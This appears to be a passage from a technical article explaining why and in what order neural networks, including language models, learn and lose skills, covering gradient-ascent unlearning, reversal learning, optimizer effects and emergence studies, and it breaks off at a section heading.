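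The order of removal depends on how closely the network has fitted each mode. Let g = s − a be the gap between a mode's full strength and its current strength. Ascent enlarges this gap, which at first grows roughly in proportion to e^(2st). After 5 units of training, the gap is 0.04 for the weakest mode, about 8 millionths for the middle one, and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the strongest. The strongest mode's gap grows fastest, but it starts so small that the mode is removed last. If all three gaps are 0.01 when ascent begins, the order is reversed and the strongest mode is removed first.

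A perfectly fitted mode has no gap and therefore no gradient, so ascent does not move it. The strongest mode here is almost perfectly fitted. Its gap is too small to represent in the 32-bit numbers often used in training, so rounding errors would determine when it started to move.

Training for longer therefore makes every mode slower to remove by ascent. Each extra unit of training adds one unit to the ascent, and the order in which the modes are removed stays the same. Training on something else can have the opposite effect. Suppose the network has fitted the mode with singular value 2 to within 0.00001, so that ascent would need 3.05 units to halve it. If a later training stage widens that gap to 0.1, ascent needs only 0.74 units.

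The gap can therefore explain two results that seem to conflict. A network trained on one fixed mix of data has fitted its most recently learned modes least well, so unlearning removes those first. A network trained in stages has just fitted the latest stage, while its fit to earlier stages may have worsened, so the latest stage could be the slowest to unlearn. Yu and colleagues found this second pattern, the recency effect, in language models. The linear calculation shows that a difference in gaps could produce the effect, but not that it did so in their models.

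Ascent can also raise the loss without removing anything. If noise has left a mode's strength a slightly above its singular value s, s − a is negative and ascent strengthens the mode faster and faster. The loss rises whether the network is losing the pattern or exaggerating it, so a high loss on the forget set doesn't by itself show that the network has forgotten the pattern.

### Training the opposite response

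Retraining can also try to replace a behaviour with its opposite, for instance by teaching a model to comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse. In a linear network this means changing a mode's target from s to −s, which researchers call reversal learning. A balanced mode then follows da/dt = −2a(s + a). At first this suppresses the mode much faster than retraining it towards zero. The strongest mode falls to 0.1 in 0.38 units of time and the weakest in 0.85, compared with between 4.5 and 5 when retraining towards zero.

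Then the balanced network stalls. Its two weights are equal, so their product can't become negative unless one of them changes sign. But training preserves w₁² − w₂² = 0, which keeps them the same size, so they approach zero together. The gradient vanishes at zero, which is the saddle point the network left when it first learned the mode. Braun and colleagues proved that the exact solution converges to this saddle point. In their simulations, small numerical errors pushed the network off it after a long delay, and the network then learned the reversed target. A network with a single layer of weights has no such saddle point and learned the reversed target without the delay.

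Less obvious changes have the same effect. Braun and colleagues trained a network on a hierarchy of living things and then swapped two neighbouring items, such as the two fish. Most of what the network had learned was still correct, but the mode that distinguished the swapped items had changed sign, and training went much more slowly.

Networks with unbalanced weights avoid the stall. If w₁² − w₂² = δ > 0, then w₁ still has size √δ when w₂ reaches zero, so the gradient on w₂ is nonzero and w₂ changes sign. For a mode with singular value 1, going from full strength to half the reversed target takes about 1.1 time units when δ = 1, 3.3 when δ = 0.1 and 7.9 when δ = 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in δ then adds about 2.3 units, so the time grows without limit as the weights approach balance.

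Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, showed that reversal succeeds for any non-zero imbalance of this kind. In their simulations, reversal slowed sharply only when the imbalance was close to zero. In another experiment, they trained networks on the hierarchy, rescaled the layers to set a chosen imbalance, and then trained them on three new tasks, including a reversal. The balanced networks learned all three more slowly.

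They also point out that LoRA, a popular way to fine-tune language models, trains the product of two small matrices, one starting at random values and the other at zero. The pair is unbalanced from the start, so a total stall seems unlikely with LoRA. Still, the relative size of the layers strongly affects how easily training can reverse a mode, and a record of when the network learned the mode would not include that size.

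### Most behaviours are not single modes

So far we have discussed removing a mode, but people usually want to remove what a network knows about some subject. The example of the canary, salmon, oak and rose shows the difference. To make the hierarchy clearer, we can add two properties to the table that Saxe and colleagues used: all four items grow, and only the plants have roots.

This table has four modes. The first, with a singular value of about 2.65, covers what all the items have in common. The second, at about 1.73, separates animals from plants. The other two both have a singular value of 1, and they separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. What the network predicts for the canary is the sum of the contributions from the first three:

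| Property of the canary | Common mode | Animal–plant mode | Canary–salmon mode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0 |

Suppose someone wants to remove everything the network has learned about the canary. Deleting the canary–salmon mode leaves the predictions for growing and moving intact, but changes those for flying and swimming to 0.5 for both animals, so the network's predictions no longer distinguish them. Deleting all three modes erases the canary, but it also erases the salmon, and the network no longer predicts that the oak and the rose grow or have roots.

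The right result is a table in which the canary's column is zero and the other columns are unchanged. Its singular values are about 2.39, 1.51 and 1. Only the oak–rose mode is the same as before. The two broad modes must weaken and change direction, so they interact during retraining, and the separate equations for each mode no longer apply.

Gradual methods also affect the canary's properties unevenly. Weight decay with λ = 1 eventually removes both fine modes and weakens the broad ones. The network's predictions for the canary fall to 0.62 for growing, 0.52 for moving and 0.26 for flying. Its prediction for swimming rises from 0 to 0.26, an error the trained network didn't make. Gradient ascent on the full loss can similarly bring back errors from early in training, such as the prediction that salmon fly.

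The network learned early that canaries grow and late that they fly, so it did not learn about the canary at a single time. A prediction based on acquisition order might work for one property and fail for another, and removing everything the network learned about canaries involves modes learned both early and late.

### What has been proved for a nonlinear network

Mathematical work on removing individual examples has made progress, although it relies on unusual data. In *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) studied networks that sort inputs into two classes and use ReLU, which replaces negative values in the hidden layer with zero. They trained only the first layer.

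The proof uses the known result that if training fits all the examples and continues for long enough, the weights of such a network converge in direction to a weighted sum of gradients, one per training example. Forgetting an example then means subtracting its term from the sum, and a single gradient ascent step of the right size on that example does exactly this.

The right step size depends on how well the network has fitted the example. As in the linear network, a well-fitted example has a small gradient, but here a larger step makes up for it. Melamed and colleagues allow the logistic loss, whose gradient shrinks quickly as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero. If the network's output for the correct class is 5, the step size has to be about 150 times the example's weight in the sum, and if the output is 10, about 22,000 times. In an experiment with ten examples,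 a step far from the right size gave a clearly worse result. Removing several examples at once requires a separate step size for each.

For a linear classifier, they proved that the step produces a classifier pointing in nearly the same direction as one retrained without the example. The guarantee for the ReLU network is weaker. After the step, its weights are close to a point that nearly satisfies the conditions a retrained network would satisfy, but there can be several such points, and retraining might lead to a different one. They also proved that the step preserves accuracy on new inputs when the data form two opposite clusters with a particular random spread. None of these results depends on when the network learned the example.

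The proofs require the training inputs to be almost perpendicular to one another, so that removing one example's term barely changes the outputs for the rest. The overlap between two inputs of roughly unit length is their inner product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and about 1 if they are identical. For a ReLU network with 100 hidden units and ten training examples, the theorem allows an overlap of at most 0.0000025. Random Gaussian inputs would need around a trillion dimensions to meet this condition. The experiment with ten examples used only 1,000 dimensions and still worked when the step size was right, so the condition is probably much stricter than necessary. However, related subjects overlap far more than the theorem allows. The canary and the salmon have an overlap of 0.67 when we describe them by their properties in the table and scale both descriptions to unit length.

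## Which assumptions of the linear theory fail in other networks

The equations for the three modes assume that the weights start very small, the components are uncorrelated, the network is linear, training uses plain gradient descent and the data never change. Most of these assumptions fail in language models. When they fail, the order of learning can weaken, reverse or disappear. The components can also become less separable, meaning that it is harder to remove one without changing the others.

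### Small initial weights

Tiny starting weights give stronger modes time to grow much larger than weaker ones. Jacot and colleagues worked out how small the weights have to be. They drew the weights at random with variance w^(−γ), where w is the number of units in each hidden layer and γ sets the scale, and compared the starting point's distance to the nearest saddle with its distance to the nearest optimal solution.

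In very wide networks the result changes abruptly at γ = 1, hence the term "phase transition". If a network with four layers of weights becomes a hundred times wider with γ = 0.8, the distance to the nearest solution falls to about a quarter and the distance to the nearest saddle rises by more than half. With γ = 2, the same widening reduces the distance to the nearest saddle to a tenth and leaves the distance to the nearest solution about the same.

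Below the threshold the network is in the lazy regime, where a solution is so close to the initial weights that each weight moves only slightly and the tangent kernel stays almost constant. Above it, in the rich regime, the weights change a lot and the network learns new internal features.

In the lazy regime, the input-output table changes as if the network had a single table of weights. With whitened inputs, all modes therefore reach half strength at the same time. With correlated inputs, the order depends on the inputs, and the network first learns whatever relies on the directions in which they vary most.

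In the lazy regime with whitened inputs, every gap shrinks at the same rate, so the order of removal disappears as well. After 5 units of training, gradient ascent would take 4.31 units to return each of the three modes to half strength, compared with 3.96, 3.10 and 1.55 units in the rich regime.

Lazy training can also make a component harder to isolate. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to complete a 30-by-30 table of rank one from a fifth of its entries. In the lazy regime, the solutions had almost full rank, so the one component in the data became nearly thirty in the network, and there was no single mode to delete. These solutions predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero would. With small starting weights, the error on those entries came close to zero.

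Networks can also fall between the regimes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) reports simulations in which larger starting weights gradually shortened the plateaus, while the network still learned roughly from simple to complex. It also reports clear stages from large, low-rank starting weights, far from any saddle. Small starting weights are therefore the usual way to produce an ordered sequence, but not the only one.

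### Uncorrelated components

When components are correlated, a network can learn one of them early and switch it off later. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) showed this in a network simple enough to solve completely. A diagonal linear network gives each input feature its own two weights and multiplies the feature by their product, but the features can still be correlated in the data. In the limit where the starting weights approach zero, training jumps between saddles, and each saddle is the best fit that uses only the features with non-zero multipliers.

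In their two-feature example, the correct multipliers are −0.2 and 2. The features have a correlation of about 0.63, and the first is much larger on average. (Their printed data matrix seems to contain a misprint, and a last entry of 0.1 reproduces the jumps they describe.) Training goes through these stages:

| Stage | First multiplier | Second multiplier | Loss, as a share of the starting loss |
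|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| After the first jump | 0.2 | 0 | 86% |
| After the second jump | 0 | 1.6 | 9% |
| After the third jump | −0.2 | 2 | 0% |

The network initially uses the first feature as a substitute for the second. The two tend to rise and fall together, so a positive multiplier on the first reduces the error even though the correct multiplier is negative. Once the network has learned the second feature, the substitute no longer helps. The first multiplier should then become negative, but it gets stuck at zero for the same reason that a balanced network stalls in reversal learning. In this example it stays there for about 70 per cent of the training time.

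Emergence time would be misleading here because the first feature would count as learned early, even though the network later dropped it and relearned it with the opposite sign. Pesme and Flammarion also proved that if the features are nearly uncorrelated and the correct multipliers differ enough in size, the network learns the features one at a time, largest multiplier first, and never drops one.

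Correlation also makes removal harder, even when every feature has its own weights. Deleting the second feature from the trained network leaves a multiplier of −0.2 on the first, which makes the loss about 1.4 times that of a network that always outputs zero. A network retrained on the first feature alone would use a multiplier of 0.2, and its loss would be 86 per cent of the zero-output network's. Removing one feature properly therefore requires refitting the other.

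### Linear units

Researchers have proved much less about deep ReLU networks. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) analysed how training leaves the first saddle, where all weights are zero. They proved that along the fastest way out, the deeper layers have one dominant component and the ReLU has little effect in those layers.

The guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. It limits how much of the sum of a layer's squared singular values can come from values other than the largest. The limit depends on a constant set by the data and the speed of escape. If that constant is 1, the limit drops below 100 per cent only after layer 81.

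Unlike a linear network, a ReLU network may begin by learning more than one component in its first layer. In one example, a network with three layers of weights has to fit eight evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels. The fastest escape route with one component in every layer has a speed of 0.414, while a route with two components in the first layer has a speed of 0.5. In simulations, wider networks were more likely to find the faster route.

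The behaviour at later saddles is still a conjecture, with some experimental support. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST and saw two saddles. One dominant singular value emerged in every layer after the first saddle, and a second appeared towards the end of training. The plateaus were less distinct in a four-layer network.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a mechanism that many architectures share. They measured the complexity of a solution by the number of units it needs, where a unit can be a hidden neuron, a filter in an image network or an attention head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the design behind most language models, that combine information from different positions in a text.

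They proved two results that cover all these architectures:

- Any point where the gradient is zero in a narrow network has a counterpart in a wider one that computes the same function. One way to construct it is to copy a unit and divide its output weight between the two copies.
- Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. The network then behaves as if it had one unit fewer.

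A wide network therefore contains the saddles and training paths of narrower ones, but training won't necessarily follow them. Zhang and colleagues studied whether it does in two-layer networks whose units are linear or quadratic in their own weights, relying partly on heuristic arguments. The quadratic case includes linear attention, which leaves out ordinary attention's normalising step, the softmax.

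Linear networks and linear attention learn in stages for different reasons. The modes of a linear network separate because their singular values differ, and all hidden units take part in each mode. In linear attention, differences in the random starting weights separate the heads, so one head learns a component almost alone. For example, if each head follows the simplified equation dv/dt = v² and two heads start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second has reached only 0.038 when the first reaches 1.

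When Zhang and colleagues made the relevant singular values equal in simulations, the intermediate plateaus disappeared from the linear network but remained in linear attention. Separate steps in a loss curve therefore don't prove that the data made one component easier to learn than another.

In this simple kind of linear attention, deleting one head can remove one component. In a linear network, deleting one hidden unit slightly weakens every mode, so removing a single mode requires deleting a direction that runs across all the units.

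Some nonlinear networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle. Tanh, an S-shaped function, is almost linear near zero, so a two-layer tanh network starts out much like a linear one, with all its units lining up in one direction. But these units don't act as a single unit once their weights grow, so nothing directs training towards the next saddle. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture, but they don't prove how training proceeds.

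Later learning may also reuse earlier units. Bantzis and colleagues note that in shallow nonlinear networks, a group of neurons that acts as one can split in two at a later saddle. If the new group learns something different, it may be harder to remove one group without affecting the other, because they share an origin.

### Plain gradient descent

Under plain gradient descent, a mode with a larger gradient grows faster. Developers usually train language models with other optimizers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes). Adam, long the standard choice, adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek-V4's developers used. Muon adjusts the table of proposed changes to a layer so that its non-zero singular values are approximately equal.

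One analysis of a two-layer linear network uses a simplified Muon that makes the singular values of each update exactly equal and has no momentum (it ignores gradients from earlier steps). All modes then grow at the same speed, so the weakest finish first. In suitable units of time, modes with singular values 4, 2 and 1 reach half their final strength at 1.41, 1.00 and 0.71. Gradient descent gives the opposite order, but the two orders differ in this way only if each mode is compared with its own final strength, because under the simplified Muon all three modes reach a strength of 0.5 at the same time.

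The equal speeds also change how modes are removed. Suppose every mode is still slightly short of full strength, and someone runs simplified Muon in reverse to raise the loss. The three modes fall to half strength after 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 units, however small their initial gaps from full strength, because the optimizer enlarges small gradients enough to keep the speeds equal. Differences in these gaps could explain the recency effect under plain gradient ascent, but not under this optimizer.

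In linear attention, simplified Muon learns all heads together. Components with larger eigenvalues, along which the inputs vary more, finish first, but only by a modest margin. A component with eight times the eigenvalue of another takes half as long to learn.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested the full Muon on MNIST images with one extra bright pixel, whose position also indicated the digit. When the pixel's position indicated a different digit from the one in the image, a network trained with stochastic gradient descent tended to follow the digit in the image, while one trained with Muon tended to follow the pixel. A bright enough pixel became the stronger feature, so gradient descent did not always rely on it less than Muon did.

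The optimizer can also affect whether a network stores knowledge once or several times. In another experiment, a linear network had to apply the same simple rule between seven input formats and seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. It learned one shared rule that also worked for the other 35 when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but memorised the combinations it had seen when trained with simplified Muon. Removing the shared rule would affect every combination, while removing a memorised combination might leave the others intact. These experiments are small, and Dragutinović and colleagues don't claim to know how Muon affects large models.

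Sharpness-aware minimisation changes the timing much less. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization in LLMs*, proved that in early training of linear attention, this makes the learning times of components more even. Their approximate equations for a component with eigenvalue λ are

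dv/dt = λ²v² for gradient descent, and

dv/dt = λ²(v² − kv) for sharpness-aware minimisation,

where k is a small constant that depends on the size of the extra move. The factor λ² multiplies everything in both equations. A component with twice the eigenvalue therefore still gets through early learning at least four times as fast, and the order stays the same. In simulations, the drops in loss were more evenly spaced throughout training. Gangavarapu and colleagues got a similar effect with gradient descent by repeating the training examples that a network learns late, so developers can also influence the timing through the data.

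The evidence on Adam is less direct. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares it with gradient descent in two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate clusters of points. Gradient descent found a straight boundary, while Adam found a more complex one that was closer to optimal. This suggests that Adam has a weaker preference for simple solutions, but the comparison covers only the final boundary, not the order in which the network learned its features.

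### One unchanging data distribution

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* that a temporary change early in training can have permanent effects. Biologists call a similar effect in animals a critical learning period. For example, covering one of a kitten's eyes early in life can permanently damage vision in that eye.

Their first network had two four-layer pathways, A and B, whose outputs were added together. They stopped B from learning for 150 epochs at different points in training. When they did this at the start, A learned every feature and B never learned any. From epoch 400, the interruption affected only the features the network had not yet learned. From epoch 750, it made almost no difference, and the pathways shared every feature equally.

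B could not catch up after the early interruption because A already had larger weights for every feature, and the pathway with larger weights learns faster. A finished learning each feature before B had learned much of it, which left no error for B to correct. The finished network computed the same function in all three cases, so nobody could tell from its outputs where the features were stored. But deleting pathway A would erase every feature after an early interruption and only halve each one after a late interruption.

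*Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) points out that this effect comes from an artificial defect in one half of the network. The effect therefore doesn't show that an ordinary change of training data would move features from one part of a network to another.

Kleinman and colleagues did change the data in a second experiment. A three-layer linear network had to complete a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 known entries. It first trained on a table of rank 10 and then on a different one of rank 5. If the first stage was long, the network kept more than five components and made larger errors on the missing entries than a network trained only on the second table. The first stage did no lasting harm if the switch came before the network had learned many modes, or if the first table had rank 2 or 5.

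With 4,000 known entries, the network ended up with five components regardless of its earlier training. This helps reconcile the result with Braun and colleagues' finding that once a linear network has fully learned a new task, its input-output table keeps nothing from an earlier one. Their whitened data determined the whole table, but when the data leave many tables possible, training can stop at one that still contains parts of the old task. Further training therefore reliably removes old components only where the new data rule them out.

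### Effects on order and separability

| Assumption | Order of learning without it | Separability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small initial weights | The network learns all modes together if the inputs are whitened | One component in the data can become many in the network |
| Uncorrelated components | A feature learned early can disappear and return with the opposite sign | Removing one feature means refitting the others |
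| Linear units | Proofs cover only the first step in deep ReLU networks; in linear attention, random starting weights help to create the stages | A component may have its own attention head or share units with others |
| Plain gradient descent | Simplified Muon completes weak modes first in linear networks; sharpness-aware minimisation keeps the order but evens out the timing | The network may store knowledge once or in several copies |
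| Unchanging data | Modes left over from an earlier stage affect what the network learns next | Training history can determine where the network stores a feature, and old components can survive later training |

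## The order in which language models acquire skills

To compare the order in which different language models learn skills, Liu and colleagues ran their 91 tasks on ten models from four families. The models have between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and were trained on different mixes of text.

Of these tasks, 53 are simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composites, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which chain simple tasks together. The main comparison used a threshold of 80 per cent accuracy to determine emergence time.

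### A similar order across models

Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and compared the rankings for all 45 pairs of models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two models learned the tasks in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64, between a large OLMo-2 model and the smallest Pythia model. Copying came first in almost every model, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

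When emergence was instead defined as reaching half of a model's own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53, and the correlation for the least similar pair was below 0.1. Under this definition, a small model that never translates more than 10 per cent of words correctly would count as having learned the task at 5 per cent, perhaps very early, although it can barely translate. A larger model whose best score is 90 per cent would have to reach 45 per cent.

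Fixed thresholds are also flawed, because they partly measure how hard a task is. A hard task reaches 80 per cent late or never in every model, and tasks that never reach it tie for last place in the ranking, which probably raises the correlations. The two definitions would give different lists of "early" and "late" skills for predicting removability.

The checkpoints are also about 20 billion tokens apart, and a model's behaviour can change a lot between them. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tracked how Pythia models completed sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a key to", where the right continuation is "Anna". The models began near chance, then favoured the repeated name, and only later learned the right answer. At its worst, a model with 160 million parameters chose correctly in 32 per cent of cases, while its loss on ordinary text kept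 falling.

The 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which both studies used, reached its low point after 2,000 steps, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Liu and colleagues included a version of this task, but their checkpoints could easily miss such a dip.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether composites emerge after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 it came before one part, and in three it came before both. The usual order may not reflect dependence, because a composite is usually harder than its parts and would tend to reach 80 per cent later even if the model learned it separately. Liu and colleagues stress that the dependencies describe how they built the tasks and may not match how the models solve them.

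They also summarised each task by the model's average internal activity when it answered correctly, and found that tasks with similar summaries had similar learning curves. They used these similarities to predict the learning curve of a composite task they had left out. The predictions explained on average between 68 and 84 per cent of the curve's variation, depending on the model. When they predicted from simple tasks alone, the average error rose from about 0.11 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

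If skills that emerge together also use similar internal activity, removing one may damage the others because of that overlap, regardless of when the model learned them. This possibility makes it harder to separate the effects of timing from those of overlap.

### Detecting stages inside a model

Task-based tests reveal only the skills that someone thought to test. A more general approach is to track the complexity of the network's solution. One measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss.

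Take all the settings of the weights near a trained network whose loss is at most ε higher than the network's own. These settings fill a region with some volume V. As ε shrinks, so does the region, and the local learning coefficient λ gives the rate:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the exact formula sometimes includes a logarithmic factor. For example, a single mode in a two-layer linear network has two weights, but the loss depends only on their product. The low-loss settings form a thin strip around the curve w₁w₂ = s, and the strip's width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. If the loss depended on each weight separately, the low-loss region would be a small ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that it fixes few properties of the weights.

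Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by repeatedly moving the weights a little at random, keeping them close to a checkpoint, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a half-trained network has not reached, but the estimates were stable throughout training. The paper divides training into stages at the points where the curve of λ levels off.

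For a language model with two layers and about 3 million parameters, this gave five stages:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some attention heads began to link each token to the one before it |
| 8,500–17,000 | Other heads learned to use those links to continue repeated sequences |
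| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The heads that formed in the third and fourth stages make up an induction circuit. If "Captain Ahab" appears early in a text, the circuit lets the model predict "Ahab" when "Captain" appears again. These heads began to work together in the second stage, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably. This resembles silent alignment in linear networks.

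Hoogland and colleagues found that the stages coincided with changes in λ, but they did not show that one caused the other. The estimate of λ also fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler while gaining a new component. Saddle-to-saddle training in linear networks only adds components, so it does not explain this decrease.

Researchers can sometimes calculate the exact level of each loss plateau in advance if the training text is artificial. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) generated sentences from a grammar in which every symbol expands into two or three others, three levels deep. Parley then trained transformers to predict the last token of each sentence.

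At first, the transformers predicted each token using only the two tokens before it. With Parley's settings, about two tokens could complete a known group of three, which gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. But the two preceding tokens may instead be a pair that happens to follow the end of another group. This ambiguity adds about 0.52 to the loss, so the predicted first plateau is 1.21. Once a transformer can recognise the preceding group, it can resolve the ambiguity, and the loss drops to 0.69. Learning the deeper rules lowers it further.

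The measured loss followed these levels. At each stage, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could also recover the hidden grammatical symbol needed for the new prediction. The representative checkpoints for these stages ranged from step 1,024 to about step 2 million.

Where the network computed its predictions depended on the data. When every sentence had the same structure, a three-layer transformer produced the best prediction for each stage by the end of the layer with the same number. Dropping the last layer would probably remove mainly the rules the network learned last. When the structure varied, the first half of the network built up the hidden symbols and the second half gradually refined the prediction, so no single layer held the latest rules. Parley measured the order of learning and did not try to remove any rules, but the comparison suggests that networks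 can learn similar rules in a similar order and still differ in how separable those rules are.

### A general skill that gives way to a memorised one

A model can also lose an early skill without any change in its training data. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict the next output from pairs of numerical inputs and outputs produced by a hidden rule. The training rules came from a fixed set, so a model can either learn a general method that works for any rule or memorise the set and work out which rule applies.

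With 16 to 128 rules, the transformers first came close to the general method and then moved to memorising, so they got worse at puzzles with new rules. With very few rules they went straight to memorising, and with 362 or more they stayed with the general method.

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In Bayesian statistics, a solution is more likely when n · loss + λ · log n is lower, where n is the number of examples and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose memorising has a loss 0.01 lower than the general method but a λ 20 higher. The general method is more likely until n reaches about 20,000. Memorising is more likely after that, because the benefit of its lower loss grows in proportion to n while the complexity penalty grows only with log n.

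Their estimates of λ fit this account. The memorised solution became more complex as the number of rules grew, and it overtook the general method at about the point where the temporary stage began to appear. But gradient descent is not Bayesian statistics. The theory implies that every model should eventually memorise, and the models with many rules never did so during the experiment. (Networks can also move the other way, from memorising to a general method, which researchers call grokking.)

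The model learned the general method first, then lost it while training continued on the same mix of data. This is evidence against assuming that whatever a model learns first is hardest to remove.

### Learned earlier or needed later

If a later skill depends on an earlier one, removing the earlier skill is likely to damage the later one too. Emergence times cannot establish that dependence. A child may learn to tie shoelaces before learning to multiply without needing the first skill for the second. The direct test is to stop a model from learning the earlier skill and check whether the later one still appears.

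Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. Partway through training, some of its attention heads suddenly specialise in grammatical relations, for instance by linking a verb to its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To test whether the attention pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs:

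| Grammatical attention | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

With the attention pattern suppressed, the model lost a little under a third of its advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. It evidently learned much of the grammar some other way, so the scores support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for complex grammar. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds alternatives for some of these abilities.

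The attention pattern also competed with another strategy. Suppressing the pattern made the loss drop suddenly at around step 6,000, before the pattern would usually have formed. If the suppression ended well before this drop, the pattern formed sooner and more strongly than normal. If it lasted well beyond the drop, the usual sudden specialisation never happened. Ending the suppression during the drop produced the worst models. A skill can therefore support later skills and still interfere with others, which explains why brief suppression helped slightly, although the benefit faded with longer training.

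Copying is a contrasting case. It emerges first in the ranking by Liu and colleagues, and the induction circuits that perform it appear at about the same time as models generally get better at learning from examples in the prompt. Earlier researchers suggested that the circuits cause this wider ability. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on the 32 per cent of training tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted.

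The model with suppressed copying ended up 66 per cent less accurate than a normal model at repeating random sequences. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect. After 5,000 steps, accuracy was 93.5 per cent for the model with tokens left out at random, 93.7 per cent for the normal model and 13.3 per cent for the model with suppressed copying.

But the model still learned tasks whose answers it could not copy, such as continuing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya:" with "Nairobi". Across 34 such tasks, when no example in the prompt shared the right answer, it averaged 22.1 per cent and the normal model averaged 15.1 per cent. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time. The normal model had learned to copy first, but the ability apparently did not need copying at full strength.

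Some copying remained, so the experiment does not prove that a model could do without it entirely. The scores are also low, and the main results come from one run of each kind. Still, the comparison with grammar in BERT is informative. In both cases one ability emerged shortly before another, but suppressing the earlier one caused clear harm only in BERT. This shows that emergence times alone would not predict how much damage suppression causes.

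### Old and new skills can share parts

A model may stop showing a skill while keeping some of the parts that produced it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies such a case in a transformer with two attention layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then another drawing of one of them for the model to label.

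Because each character kept the same label throughout training, the network could solve the task in two ways. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which is in-context learning. Or it could memorise each character's label and choose that label from the two in the sequence. Singh and colleagues told these strategies apart by swapping the two labels. Early in training, the network mostly gave the swapped label, so it was using the sequence. By the end, it gave the memorised label every time.

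Both strategies used the same second layer, which copied a label to the output. Only the first layer changed its role. At first its heads linked each label to the character before it, and later each position attended mainly to itself. To confirm that the strategies shared a second layer, Singh and colleagues put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. At every checkpoint after the initial phase of learning, the network behaved almost exactly as it had before the swap, including at checkpoints where it still learned from the sequence.

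Deleting the second layer would therefore remove both strategies, although one appeared long before the other. By the end of training, the network no longer showed in-context learning, but much of the circuit for it was still there. When Singh and colleagues trained a new network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it made little progress for a long time. When it started with the finished network's second layer, it learned quickly. This resembles the linear network in which an editor sets only one of a mode's two weights to zero. The behaviour disappears, but the remaining weight speeds up relearning.

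Shared parts of a model can become specialised. In another run, the data allowed only the memorising strategy. The network's second layer helped a new network learn from context if it was saved after about 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not if it was saved later. How much of an old skill remains available may therefore depend on how long the model has trained on something else.

Singh and colleagues also built a small mathematical model of the competition. Each strategy needs three parts, two of which are shared, and a penalty makes it harder for the network to keep both unshared parts. The network acquires in-context learning faster, but this strategy leaves a small error, so the slower strategy eventually replaces it. If that error is zero, the faster strategy stays.

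In an experiment based on the model, the character in the sequence was exactly the same drawing as the one to be labelled. This made matching easier, and in-context learning lasted. The same change also made it last in a 12-layer transformer, at least until training ended. In-context learning appeared early in both versions of the task, but whether it lasted depended on whether the two drawings were identical.

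### The same example can help and then hurt

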